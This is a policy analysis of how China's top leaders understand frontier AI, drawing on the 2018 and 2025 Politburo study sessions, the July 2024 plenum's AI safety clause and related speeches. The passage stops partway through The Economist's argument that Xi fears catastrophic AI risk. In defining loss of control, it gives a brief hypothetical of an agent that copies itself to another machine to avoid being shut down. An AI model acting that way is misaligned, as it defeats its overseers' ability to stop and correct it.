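# How China's leaders understand frontier AI: the evidence of Politburo study sessions and plenum documents

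## Who decides in China, and which texts show what they think

A small group at the top of the Chinese Communist Party sets China's policy on artificial intelligence. Foreign governments and AI researchers want to know how this group understands the technology. Leaders who see AI as one more industry will choose differently on chips, regulation and talks with Washington from leaders who expect machines to match people at most intellectual work, or who fear that people could lose control of such machines. China's leaders rarely take questions about AI in public, so outsiders infer their views from official news reports of closed meetings, Party decisions and prepared speeches. The main texts are the reports of two Politburo meetings on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025, and a phrase about AI safety in a Party decision of July 2024. How reliable each text is as evidence of the leaders' views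 depends on who wrote it and for whom.

### The chain of authority

China's Party and government have parallel hierarchies from Beijing down to small towns. At each level the Party's leader outranks the government's, so a province's Party secretary outranks its governor. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the top of the Party as a set of nested bodies. The Central Committee has 205 members and meets in a plenum at least once a year. About two dozen of them form the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, which makes the top decisions. Xi Jinping has led the Party as general secretary since 2012. The larger body is formally senior, but in practice authority starts with Xi, and the Central Committee adopts what the Politburo brings to it.

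Purges have shrunk these bodies. The Congressional Research Service counted 23 Politburo members in April 2026, two of them under investigation. The Tribune's syndicated report *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* puts the number at 22 after the October 2026 plenum.

The State Council, the government's cabinet, administers what the Party has decided. It comprises 21 ministries, three commissions of the same rank, the central bank and an audit office. The Party's central commissions sit between the Politburo and the ministries, and each coordinates a field of policy. Xi typically chairs them but does not always manage the detail, according to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*.

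Three members of the Standing Committee matter most for AI:

- **Xi Jinping** sets the line, and the wording that others repeat is usually his.
- **Li Qiang**, second in the Party, is premier and runs the State Council. In February 2026 he chaired a State Council study session on AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through the economy, with the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory as lecturer, as 黃 (2026), in *【ＡＩ】李強：全面推進人工智能科技創新、產業發展和賦能應用*, reported from Beijing.
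- **Ding Xuexiang**, sixth in the Party, is the most senior vice premier. He also directs the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, a title that the state news agency used in Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). He gave a speech on AI self-reliance in April 2026, the subject of Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026), and in October he discussed AI governance with a group of foreign executives and academics, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

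Beijing does not officially announce how these men divide the work, as the South China Morning Post has pointed out, so outsiders cannot be certain. Ding's post at the commission became known only through a news report of a speech he gave to scientists. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*, took the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. The next scheduled opportunity to change leaders is the Party Congress in the second half of 2027. The Central Committee set that timing in October, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026).

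### Which texts carry most weight

A **plenum decision** carries the most authority. A drafting group under the Politburo writes it over several months, the Central Committee adopts it, and every ministry and province must then carry it out. For the most recent plenum, the Politburo set the agenda in July 2026 and agreed in September to submit a draft, which Xi presented on 26 October, according to Xinhua's *20th CPC Central Committee starts fifth plenary session* (2026). The Central Committee adopted the text on 29 October, the date on Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), and Xinhua published it three days later as *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2026). That resolution is about Party self-governance, not AI, but the July 2024 decision, which includes a phrase on AI safety, came about in much the same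 way. So many people review these texts that any phrase left in one has official backing, but there is seldom room to explain the reasoning behind it.

**Xi's explanation** (说明) of a major decision gives some of the reasons behind it. He presents the explanation to the Central Committee along with the draft decision, and official media may publish it afterwards under his name. The explanation has no binding force of its own, but it is the closest thing to the leadership's own account of why a point was included in the decision.

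The **study session readout** comes next. Shortly after the April 2025 session on AI, an anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, described how these meetings work. They last about two hours, usually filled mostly by an outside expert's lecture. Party functionaries choose the expert and work with him until the lecture fits the leader's priorities. One professor spent more than three months preparing for a 2013 session, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. The public sees only the readout, which summarizes Xi's closing remarks, and not the lecture or slides.

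That procedure makes it less likely that the Politburo hears a scientist out and changes its mind. ChinaTalk sees the sessions mainly as a way to fix and broadcast views the leader already holds. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates the readouts, says only that they can signal which issues the leadership thinks important. Ministries do take the remarks seriously. The industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a study session from 2019. But AI is only one of many subjects the sessions cover. The current Politburo had held 25 sessions by April 2026, according to the official list, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, on topics including border history, religion and disaster relief. Only one of them names AI as its subject in the title. Counting the 2018 session, held by an earlier Politburo, AI is the only frontier technology to have come up twice, according to *「人工智能」主題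 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*, an article on the Taiwanese news site udn.

A **Politburo meeting readout** is Xinhua's report of what the Politburo decided at a regular meeting. It is less useful than a study session readout for learning what leaders think. The study session readout gives Xi's own remarks on one subject at some length, whereas the readout of a meeting on the economy may mention AI only in a clause. One could still argue for ranking the meeting higher, since it takes decisions and a study session formally doesn't.

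**Speeches to officials** are how leaders instruct the people who have to act. Xi spoke about AI at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026. English readers may know that speech only from second-hand accounts such as TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). He raised AI again in July 2026 before the country's leading scientists. Staff write most of these speeches, and full texts may appear months later or never.

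**Speeches to foreigners** have the reverse trade-off, because they are published in full and immediately but contain no orders. The main one is Xi's keynote to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote about the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, observing that Xi's richest remarks on AI had until then come from study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave a reason for caution: as Chinese models catch up with American ones, China's leaders have more to gain from showing foreign audiences that they share those audiences' worries. Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the July 2025 conference, as Geopolitechs reported. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full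 text of the action plan that the conference released the same day.

After a plenum, the Party also publishes an **official study guide** (辅导读本), in which senior officials explain the decision's phrases to the cadres who must apply them. The guide is less authoritative than the decision but much more detailed, which makes it especially useful for interpreting a phrase as short as the one about AI safety.

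Ministry documents rank lowest and contain the most detail, such as tests, deadlines and penalties. Larger plans connect them to the top leadership. The Central Committee adopted recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025 (Singh, 2025, *China vows to build modern industrial system, tech self-reliance by 2030*), and the government released the plan the following March. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan calls it a central orienting document for Chinese policy through 2030. Ministries then write measures to match it.

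### The basic terms

**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on them. The model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in early 2025, for example, was near the frontier then but is well behind it now. Facial recognition cameras use AI but not frontier AI, and many Chinese policy texts about AI refer to systems of this kind.

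**Scaling** means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For example, a company relies on scaling when it trains its next model with ten times the computing power and expects the model to write better software as a result.

**AGI**, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A system that could replace a good lawyer, a good programmer and a good chemist would qualify. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which already includes ordinary chatbots that translate, summarise and write code.

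**Loss of control** (失控) occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. For example, an agent assigned to keep a service running might copy itself to another machine to carry on when engineers try to shut it down. "Controllable" (可控) is an older and looser word in Chinese policy. Arcesati notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, so a call for controllable AI need not concern loss of control.

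***Anquan*** (安全) covers two English words, safety and security. Safety means preventing accidents, such as a hospital system recommending a fatal dose. Security means protection against enemies, crime and disorder, such as keeping a foreign spy service from stealing the system. Chinese readers tell the two apart by context, if at all. The bilingual text of the Shanghai keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), uses both senses in a single paragraph. Xi wants AI to be 安全可控, which the English version renders as "secure and controllable". A few lines later he objects to countries that place their own 安全 above that of others, where he can only mean national security. Later in the speech, he uses the set phrase 发展和安全并重, literally "equal weight to development and *anquan*", and the translator renders 安全 as "safety and security".

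The July 2024 phrase 人工智能安全监管制度 can be translated equally well as "AI safety oversight system" or "AI security oversight system", so an English headline about "AI safety" in China may reflect a translator's choice.

### Awareness, understanding and action

A text might show that leaders have heard of an idea, that they understand it, or that they act on it. Commentators on China often conflate these three, though each needs quite different evidence.

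Even one remark can show that a leader is aware of an idea. When Xi called in Shanghai for better measures to prevent loss of control, he showed that he, or at least the people who write for him, knew of the risk.

Understanding a risk means grasping how it would come about and what would follow from it. Someone who understands loss of control can tell a system that breaks down from one that pursues its assigned goal by means nobody approved, and can see why an off switch may not be enough. The evidence for such understanding in a text would be causes, reasons and a choice between options, but official documents contain little of any of these. Arcesati's reading of the Shanghai speech is a good model. She calls it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense used by safety researchers abroad,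 meaning whether an AI system's goals match what its makers intended. Her best clue is Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which might refer to flaws within the models.

Action means that the state does something it otherwise would not, such as funding research, requiring a test or holding back a release. The evidence of action is mostly in ministry documents and in what companies have to do, well below the level of the Politburo. ChinaTalk made action the deciding test of whether China's leaders are serious about AI risk.

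None of the three guarantees the others. A regulator might order tests of new models because it fears forbidden political content, and the same tests might reveal a dangerous capability that no one in the Politburo had thought about. Leaders might also understand a danger and do nothing because they are more afraid of falling behind the United States.

### The main texts, October 2018 to November 2026

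| Date | Text | Speaker or issuing body |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo study session on the state and trends of AI; lecturer Gao Wen | Xi Jinping |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping |
| 18 July 2024 | Third Plenum decision on deepening reform | Central Committee |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session on developing and regulating AI; lecturer Zheng Nanning | Xi Jinping |
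| 26 July 2025 | Speech to the World AI Conference | Li Qiang |
| 26 July 2025 | Action Plan for Global Governance of AI | World AI Conference |
| August 2025 | Opinions on the AI Plus policy | State Council |
| 23 October 2025 | Fourth Plenum recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan | Central Committee |
| January 2026 | Speech to ministers | Xi Jinping |
| 30 January 2026 | Politburo study session on future industries; lecturer Yu Xiaohui | Xi Jinping |
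| 11 February 2026 | State Council study session on AI Plus; lecturer Zhou Bowen | Li Qiang |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | National People's Congress |
| 29 April 2026 | Speech to the Digital China Summit | Ding Xuexiang |
| 8 July 2026 | Speech to the national science awards and academicians' conference | Xi Jinping |
| 17 July 2026 | Keynote to the World AI Conference | Xi Jinping |
| 13 October 2026 | Remarks to the Tsinghua business school's advisory board | Ding Xuexiang |
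| 29 October 2026 | Fifth Plenum resolution on Party self-governance (full text 1 November) | Central Committee |

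## The two Politburo study sessions on AI

The Politburo has held two publicly known study sessions on AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. A computer scientist lectured at each, but neither readout reports what the lecturer said.

### How a session works

1. **Choosing the topic.** Topics follow the general secretary's priorities. Hu Jintao introduced the format soon after he took over the Party in 2002 and used it to consolidate his power, as ChinaTalk recounts. The Party does not explain its choices.
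2. **Preparing the lecture.** The drafts and rehearsals stay inside the Party.
3. **The lecture.** Besides explaining the subject, the lecturer makes "work recommendations" (工作建议). The readouts record that he made some, but not what they were.
4. **The discussion.** Xinhua gives this one sentence, to the effect that Politburo members listened attentively and discussed the matter. Nobody outside learns who asked what, or whether anyone disagreed.
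5. **Xi's remarks.** Xi speaks last. The Party does not release a recording or transcript with the readout.
6. **The readout.** Xinhua condenses the remarks into reported speech, in paragraphs that open with "Xi pointed out" or "Xi stressed", and publishes them the same day or the next.

State television footage shows little beyond who attended. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, reported that General He Weidong, a Politburo member, did not appear in the April 2025 footage and described this as another sign that he was in trouble.

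The discussion would be the best evidence of what the leaders understand, because their questions would show what they had grasped. The readout is much weaker evidence, since Xi's remarks need not reflect anything he heard at the session.

Politburo study sessions under Xi take place about every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The official lists of sessions and meetings on People's Daily Online show a slower recent pace, with only six sessions from April 2025 to April 2026, each on the same day as a full meeting. On the day of the AI session, the full meeting dealt with the economy.

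Not every study session has an outside expert, although the same translator's note describes one as a fixture. In four of the sessions listed since October 2022, Politburo members gave the talks. Of the other twenty lecturers, twelve worked for Party departments, state bodies, the armed forces or their research institutes. Zheng Nanning, the 2025 lecturer on AI, was one of only seven listed as working at a university.

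The study sessions have several purposes besides teaching the leaders. The introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of the first AI readout, quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who lists sending signals to lower officials, building consensus at the top, helping to get policy carried out and improving the leaders' image. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in the forum that DigiChina held on the 2025 session, still regards the meetings as important chances for experts to inform the leadership. For Xi himself, ChinaTalk's view that the sessions mostly confirm what he already believes is more convincing, given the long preparation. But most or all of the other members presumably did not help prepare the lecture, so it may have been a real briefing for them.

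### October 2018

The first AI session, on the current state and trends of AI, came a little over a year after the government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set goals up to 2030. ChinaTalk presumes that the session served to clarify how officials should interpret and carry out the plan. According to the readout, Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, gave the lecture. He also belonged to an advisory committee that the authorities had set up that year to help implement the plan, according to DigiChina.

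Xi began by calling AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" (头雁) effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along behind it. He credited its rapid progress to the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science. He said its new characteristics included deep learning, cooperation between humans and machines, and autonomous operation. Deep learning means training many-layered networks of simple computing units on large numbers of examples. Its mention is the closest either readout comes to describing how AI systems are built.

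Most of what followed was economic policy. Xi wanted scientists to venture into the "no man's land" at the frontier of research, and wanted core technologies firmly in China's own hands. He discussed uses of AI at length, from schools, hospitals and elder care to smart cities, policing and government decisions. He addressed risk near the end, in the paragraph on people's livelihoods. He told officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He closed by telling leading cadres to study the frontier of science and technology and grasp how AI develops.

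### April 2025

The obvious reason for returning to AI was DeepSeek, whose models had impressed the world that winter. ChinaTalk points out that if planning began in January 2025, a few months of preparation would have led to a session in April. It also observes that the session came about as long after the launch of ChatGPT as the 2018 session did after AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. ChinaTalk dates that match to November 2016, but it took place in March, which makes the gaps more similar, at about 31 months for AlphaGo and 29 for ChatGPT. Still, two cases are too few to establish how fast the Party reacts to AI, and DeepSeek's success would be enough to explain the date.

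This time the subject was 加强人工智能发展和监管, "strengthening the development and regulation of AI". Xi's remarks take up six paragraphs. He said that China's overall strength in AI had made a leap but that weaknesses remained in basic theory and key technologies. He called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, for closer ties between research and industry, and for help from tax policy, government procurement and intellectual property rules. He then discussed education, followed by one paragraph on risk and one on international cooperation.

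The sentence about weaknesses is one of the most useful in the readout for judging whether China's leaders think they are behind, but not every English translation includes it. CSET's version leaves it out, so Xi appears to urge officials to face "disparities" without having said what they are. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which sets the Chinese and English side by side, includes the sentence, as does Sinocism's translation.

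### The two readouts side by side

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A strategic technology leading a new technological revolution; "lead goose" effect; deep learning, autonomous operation | A strategic technology leading a new technological revolution; "profoundly changing" how people live and work | Main formula repeats; the goose and the technical features are gone |
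| Chips and software | Core technologies in China's own hands; no mention of chips | High-end chips, basic software, and an independent and controllable (自主可控) system of hardware and software | Aim repeats; chips and basic software are new |
| Data and computing power | Vast data as an advantage; supercomputing as a driver of AI; "intelligent" infrastructure | Abundant data as an advantage; coordinated building of computing infrastructure; open sharing of data | Data advantage repeats; the call for computing infrastructure is new |
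| Applications | Industry, health, education, elder care, smart cities, public security, government decisions | Traditional and future industries; scientific research; "application-oriented" in the headline | Industry repeats; AI for science is new; public security is gone |
| Talent | High-level training platforms; a reserve of talent | AI education at every level of schooling and for the public; career support; better evaluation of researchers | Training repeats; mass education is new |
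| Policy support | A general call for more | Intellectual property, tax, procurement, access to facilities, finance | Specific tools are new |
| Law | Research legal, ethical and social issues; establish and improve laws and ethics | "Hasten" to write and improve laws, policies, application norms and ethics | Aim repeats; urgency and application norms are new |
| Risk | Analyse and prevent potential risks; protect the people's interests and national security; "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, warning and emergency response; "safety, reliability, and controllability" | Closing phrase repeats; the system for responding is new; national security is gone |
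| International cooperation | None; AI as a means to gain the initiative in global competition | AI as an "international public good"; help for the Global South; common rules and standards | New |

The table shows that Xi expanded on his earlier position more than he changed direction. In 2018 he wanted core technologies under Chinese control. By 2025, after more than two years of American and allied export controls on chips, he could name the ones China lacked. ChinaTalk reads the new prominence of applications as a sign that the leadership cares more about spreading existing technology than about inventing more of it. That fits the headline, but in the same remarks Xi said that China could not take the lead without breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools.

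Xi used the same phrase, 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"), in 2018 and 2025, as the editor's notes to DigiChina's forum show. DigiChina translated the first word as "secure" in 2018, whereas most English versions of the 2025 text have "safe" or "safety". This difference could mislead readers into thinking that Xi had moved from worrying about enemies to worrying about accidents.

The clause just before that phrase is new. In it Xi called for a system of "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). This is more concrete than anything about risk in the 2018 readout, but Xi gave no example of a danger, set no threshold for a warning and named no agency to issue one. The 2018 readout at least indicated that the risks might threaten the people's interests and national security.

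Analysts have traced the new clause to different sources. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and in the February 2025 revision of the national emergency response plan. ChinaTalk links the clause to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the association circulated documents that included the aim of setting early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Both accounts may be right. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor whom ChinaTalk counts among the experts worried about AI safety, has lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. But China's ordinary emergency planning is enough to explain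 the wording, so the clause does not show that the Politburo had existential risk in mind.

English versions describe both the opportunities and the risks as "unprecedented", but the Chinese uses two different words. The opportunities are 前所未有, the usual word for "unprecedented", while the risks are 前所未遇, literally "never before encountered". Xi may have meant that the risks are enormous, but the word means only that they are new.

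### The lecturers and their views

Gao Wen is best known scientifically for his work on video compression and computer vision. He also directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has military ties. ChinaTalk points to a paper he co-wrote on technical countermeasures for the security risks of AGI, a subject on which few Chinese scientists of his rank have published. The paper appeared in 2021, so it doesn't show that he raised AGI when he addressed the Politburo in 2018.

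Zheng Nanning works mainly on computer vision and pattern recognition, the branch of AI concerned with identifying faces, objects and signals. He has increasingly worked on robotics and industrial automation, and in 2023 he gave a talk on "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a physical body. He is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he set up one of China's first undergraduate programmes in AI, and was once chief scientist for information science in a major state research programme.

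ChinaTalk reports that from at least 2016 until 2021, Zheng described his field as facing three big challenges. Machines would have to learn without teachers, perceive and understand the world as people do, and acquire self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own situation. Large language models have arguably met the first challenge, since they learn from huge amounts of text that nobody has labelled. Zheng presented the third as a research goal, though it would alarm many safety researchers. He has been cautious about risk in general terms, calling AI a double-edged sword, recalling that technology has brought disasters before, and asking for help from philosophy, law and the humanities. He has also told scientists to avoid both hyping AI and belittling real advances.

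Zheng's opinions can't be safely attributed to the people who listened to him, because nobody outside knows which ones he voiced and which he had to leave out. Planners probably choose a lecturer because his opinions already fit the leader's. The readout also shows no clear sign of his influence. It doesn't mention his three challenges or robots, and the points that do match his writings, such as combining basic research with practical use and bringing in law and ethics, were already in the readout of the 2018 session, where Gao was the lecturer.

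Analysts have nevertheless drawn opposite conclusions from the choice of Zheng. Helen Toner of CSET, relying on Concordia AI's description of him, saw an old-school researcher from outside the areas that were booming. She took this as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in large language models and agents. ChinaTalk stressed that both men had spoken publicly about risk and likened Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning who now warn of catastrophe. The comparison fits Zheng poorly, because his known warnings are much milder than theirs. Toner is right about his field, but the planners may have chosen him simply because a senior professor who knew how to address officials was the safest option.

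### How analysts read the 2025 session

**How much was new?** Toner found the readout strikingly consistent with earlier Party messages, given how much the technology had changed. It contains nothing on generative AI, large language models, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), agents, AGI or superintelligence. Xi had at least mentioned deep learning in 2018, which strengthens her point. She added that the leaders were clearly aware of recent developments, since Chinese regulators had been working on generative AI, and that they might just prefer not to dwell on it before an outside audience. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* called the priorities "not-so-new" and described provincial leaders hurrying to fall into line. Kevin Neville, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, saw the goals of the 2017 plan repeated with more urgency. He thought that outsiders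 exaggerate how unusual China's policy is, since governments everywhere face similar pressures.

**Do the leaders want AGI?** Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded from the emphasis on applications that China thinks it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI widely rather than by racing to AGI. She pointed out that after ChatGPT's release the government worked on markets, computing power and data for everyone instead of concentrating resources on a few chosen AGI companies. Triolo said China's leaders increasingly sense that Washington is racing towards AGI to gain a decisive advantage over them, and probably regard falling behind as an existential threat. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought policymakers tacitly supported AGI, provided it had economic uses and basic safety mechanisms.

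Costigan starts from Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research. She links it to American AI executives' use of the term for leaps in what their models can do, and to several uses in the Chinese press. But Xi's phrase, 科研范式变革, refers to a change in how scientists do research, and someone who had never heard of AGI could use it. The text supports Loke on priorities, but a leadership could want adoption first and AGI later. ChinaTalk called the session a continuation of ambiguity: Xi did not emphasize AGI, but planning computing power nationally and opening up data are steps that a country seeking AGI would also take.

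**Analysts disagreed about whether the passage on risk was a turning point.** Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought it was. He called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to that date, expected regulation soon and inferred that the China AI Safety and Development Association was gaining influence. Wagner and Zhou also noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented, and that a whole paragraph on safety (two sentences) was unusual at this level. But they found that Xi had amplified existing policy without changing its direction. The agencies that write China's AI standards already had detailed work plans, so his call for speed might not change much. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered frontier risks. ChinaTalk was impressed by the new language but described the association as, for now, mostly a talking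 shop for dealing with foreigners.

Singer's case rests partly on a translation. He wrote that Xi had borrowed the term "global public good" from a 2024 statement on AI safety that Chinese and foreign scientists issued in Venice. Xi's words were 国际公共产品, an *international* public good, and ChinaTalk noted two differences. "International" suggests dealings between countries, which need not treat all countries alike. More importantly, the scientists were describing AI *safety* as a good that everyone shares, whereas Xi was describing AI itself, in a paragraph on helping poorer countries build up their technology. ChinaTalk still grants that Xi may have borrowed the term.

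Sinocism read the passage on chips as more bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, and the paragraph on international cooperation as a smart reply to a draft American rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) predicted a wave of central and local subsidies, part of which overexcited local officials would waste on weak local companies. These are forecasts about how others would respond, and they could be right regardless of how well the Politburo understood the technology.

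### Sessions since April 2025

The public record through the end of July 2026 shows no third session on AI. In mid-July, udn counted two, and the session on 30 July was about the armed forces.

Three sessions on other subjects were related to AI. In November 2025 the Politburo studied the governance of online content and behaviour with Shi Jianzhong, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. That subject is closely related to AI regulation because, according to Wagner and Zhou, Chinese rules for AI deal largely with political content, privacy and bias. In January 2026 the Politburo studied future industries, a category that includes embodied intelligence. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Xinhua reported that at the July 2026 session Xi told the armed forces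 to make more use of unmanned intelligent technology and gradually build an "intelligentised" military system (智能化军事体系). The published remarks include nothing about human control of such weapons.

The official list also skips the thirteenth session, going straight from the twelfth, in February 2024, to the fourteenth, in May. Either People's Daily Online left out an entry or the Politburo held a session that spring without announcing the subject or the lecturer. If the Politburo doesn't always announce what it studies, it may have studied AI more often than outsiders know.

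### Other ways experts reach the leaders

On 29 April, four days after the 2025 session, Xi visited Shanghai's 模速空间, a centre that houses and supports start-ups working on large models, udn reports. Such visits show him current products more directly than a lecture by a specialist in computer vision would, though hosts prepare them just as carefully.

Company founders have had direct access to the leadership too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke at a consultation that Premier Li Qiang held in January 2025 and attended Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs the following month. Founders know frontier AI better than most professors, but they also depend on the state's goodwill, so they have reason to be careful about what they say.

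The State Council's study session on AI Plus in February 2026 had a lecturer much closer to current work on large models, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Individual scientists also have standing of their own. Xi once wrote a letter of high praise to Andrew Yao, a celebrated computer scientist who takes part in the international dialogues on AI safety. ChinaTalk reads the letter as a hopeful sign, but Yao has also trained many of China's best computer scientists, which could by itself explain the letter.

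China's legislature also holds expert lectures and has published at least one on AI. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is an English translation of a lecture on AI's development and social effects that Tan Tieniu gave to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The translation appeared a month after Gao's session. Tan is a professor of computer vision and pattern recognition, the same fields as Zheng's. His audience ranked below the Politburo, but its chairman also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, so at least one of China's top leaders probably heard a lecture on AI that outsiders can read.

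## The Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight, and what later meetings added

In July 2024 the Central Committee called for China to set up a safety oversight system for artificial intelligence. The instruction is twelve characters long (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The Committee did not define the system, name the dangers it should guard against or give the job to any ministry. Analysts have had to infer the meaning from where the phrase appears in the document and from the study materials that the Party issued afterwards.

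The phrase comes from the decision (决定) of the Third Plenum, which met from 15 to 18 July 2024. The official translators call the document a "resolution". Third plenums have usually dealt with economic reform, and the one in 1978 began Reform and Opening Up. AI was not a main subject of the 2024 text, which runs to 50 pages and contains 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029, according to *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise's selection of key passages for ChinaTalk.

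Xi chaired the drafting group, which he formed in November 2023, with three other Standing Committee members, Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, as his deputies. Xi gave these details in his explanation of the decision, and *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms*, a briefing from the consultancy Hutong Research dated the day after the text came out, also includes them. Ding directs the Party's science and technology commission, so at least one of the four had a professional reason to care about the AI clause, but they were overseeing 300 measures and may not have spent long on any one of them. Li Qiang was not in the group, although his State Council would have to carry out much of the work.

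### The four passages on AI

| Subject | Chinese | English | Place in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an industry | 战略性产业 | One of several "strategic industries", with aerospace, new energy, biomedicine and quantum technology | "New quality productive forces" (growth through advanced technology) |
| Generative AI | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 | "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" | Governance of cyberspace and public opinion |
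| Cooperation abroad | 多边合作平台 | Multilateral platforms for cooperation on AI, energy, tax, finance and other fields | Belt and Road cooperation |
| AI safety | 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度 | Strengthen the cybersecurity system and "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Public security governance, under national security |

The Committee wanted to *improve* (完善) the mechanisms for generative AI and *strengthen* (加强) the cybersecurity system, but to *establish* (建立) safety oversight of AI. China had already issued rules for generative AI in 2023, so judging by these verbs, the drafters seem to have regarded safety oversight as something separate that did not yet exist.

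The nouns are vaguer. 监管 covers both supervision and regulation, and *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) suggests "AI safety supervision and regulation system" as a more direct translation. 制度 can mean a set of rules and procedures, so the phrase need not mean a new agency. The Chinese also does not indicate whether there will be one system or several.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". The Party's translators chose "safety" where it applies to AI, but "cybersecurity" earlier in the same sentence and "biosafety and biosecurity" in an earlier item about biological hazards. The official English therefore treats AI as a safety problem, but the translators' choice may not reflect what the drafters meant, and other Chinese writers have chosen differently. Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used "security"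 for the same phrase when they titled their article *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* in English.

### What stands beside the safety clause

The clause is in the public safety subsection of the decision's section on national security. According to Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, the subsection starts with emergency response and disaster prevention and relief. It also covers food and drug safety, then monitoring, early warning and control of biological risks. A later sentence covers both cybersecurity and AI.

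Most of these hazards can hurt large numbers of people, and the state has to prevent them or respond quickly. Sheehan concludes that the Party had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, similarly said the plenum treated AI safety as both a national security and a public safety issue.

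Placement cannot show what kind of AI accident or attack the drafters imagined, because the neighbouring hazards have very different causes. Floods are unintended, contaminated medicine usually results from negligence or greed, and cyberattacks are deliberate. An AI system that escaped human control would fit in this list, but so would criminals using a chatbot to make a poison, or a faulty model shutting down a power grid. The list also includes food safety, so a hazard did not have to threaten civilisation to be included.

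### The case that leaders fear severe risk

The boldest reading appeared in The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024). "Doomers" are people who believe that AI, left unchecked, could threaten humanity's existence, and the magazine called the plenum Xi's clearest signal yet that he took their concerns seriously. Its case depends on four premises:

1. Xi and his colleagues had heard warnings about catastrophic AI risk.
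2. The Central Committee put AI alongside hazards such as epidemics and natural disasters.
3. It had never before called for oversight of AI safety.
4. The study guide for officials connected AI with the fate of humanity.

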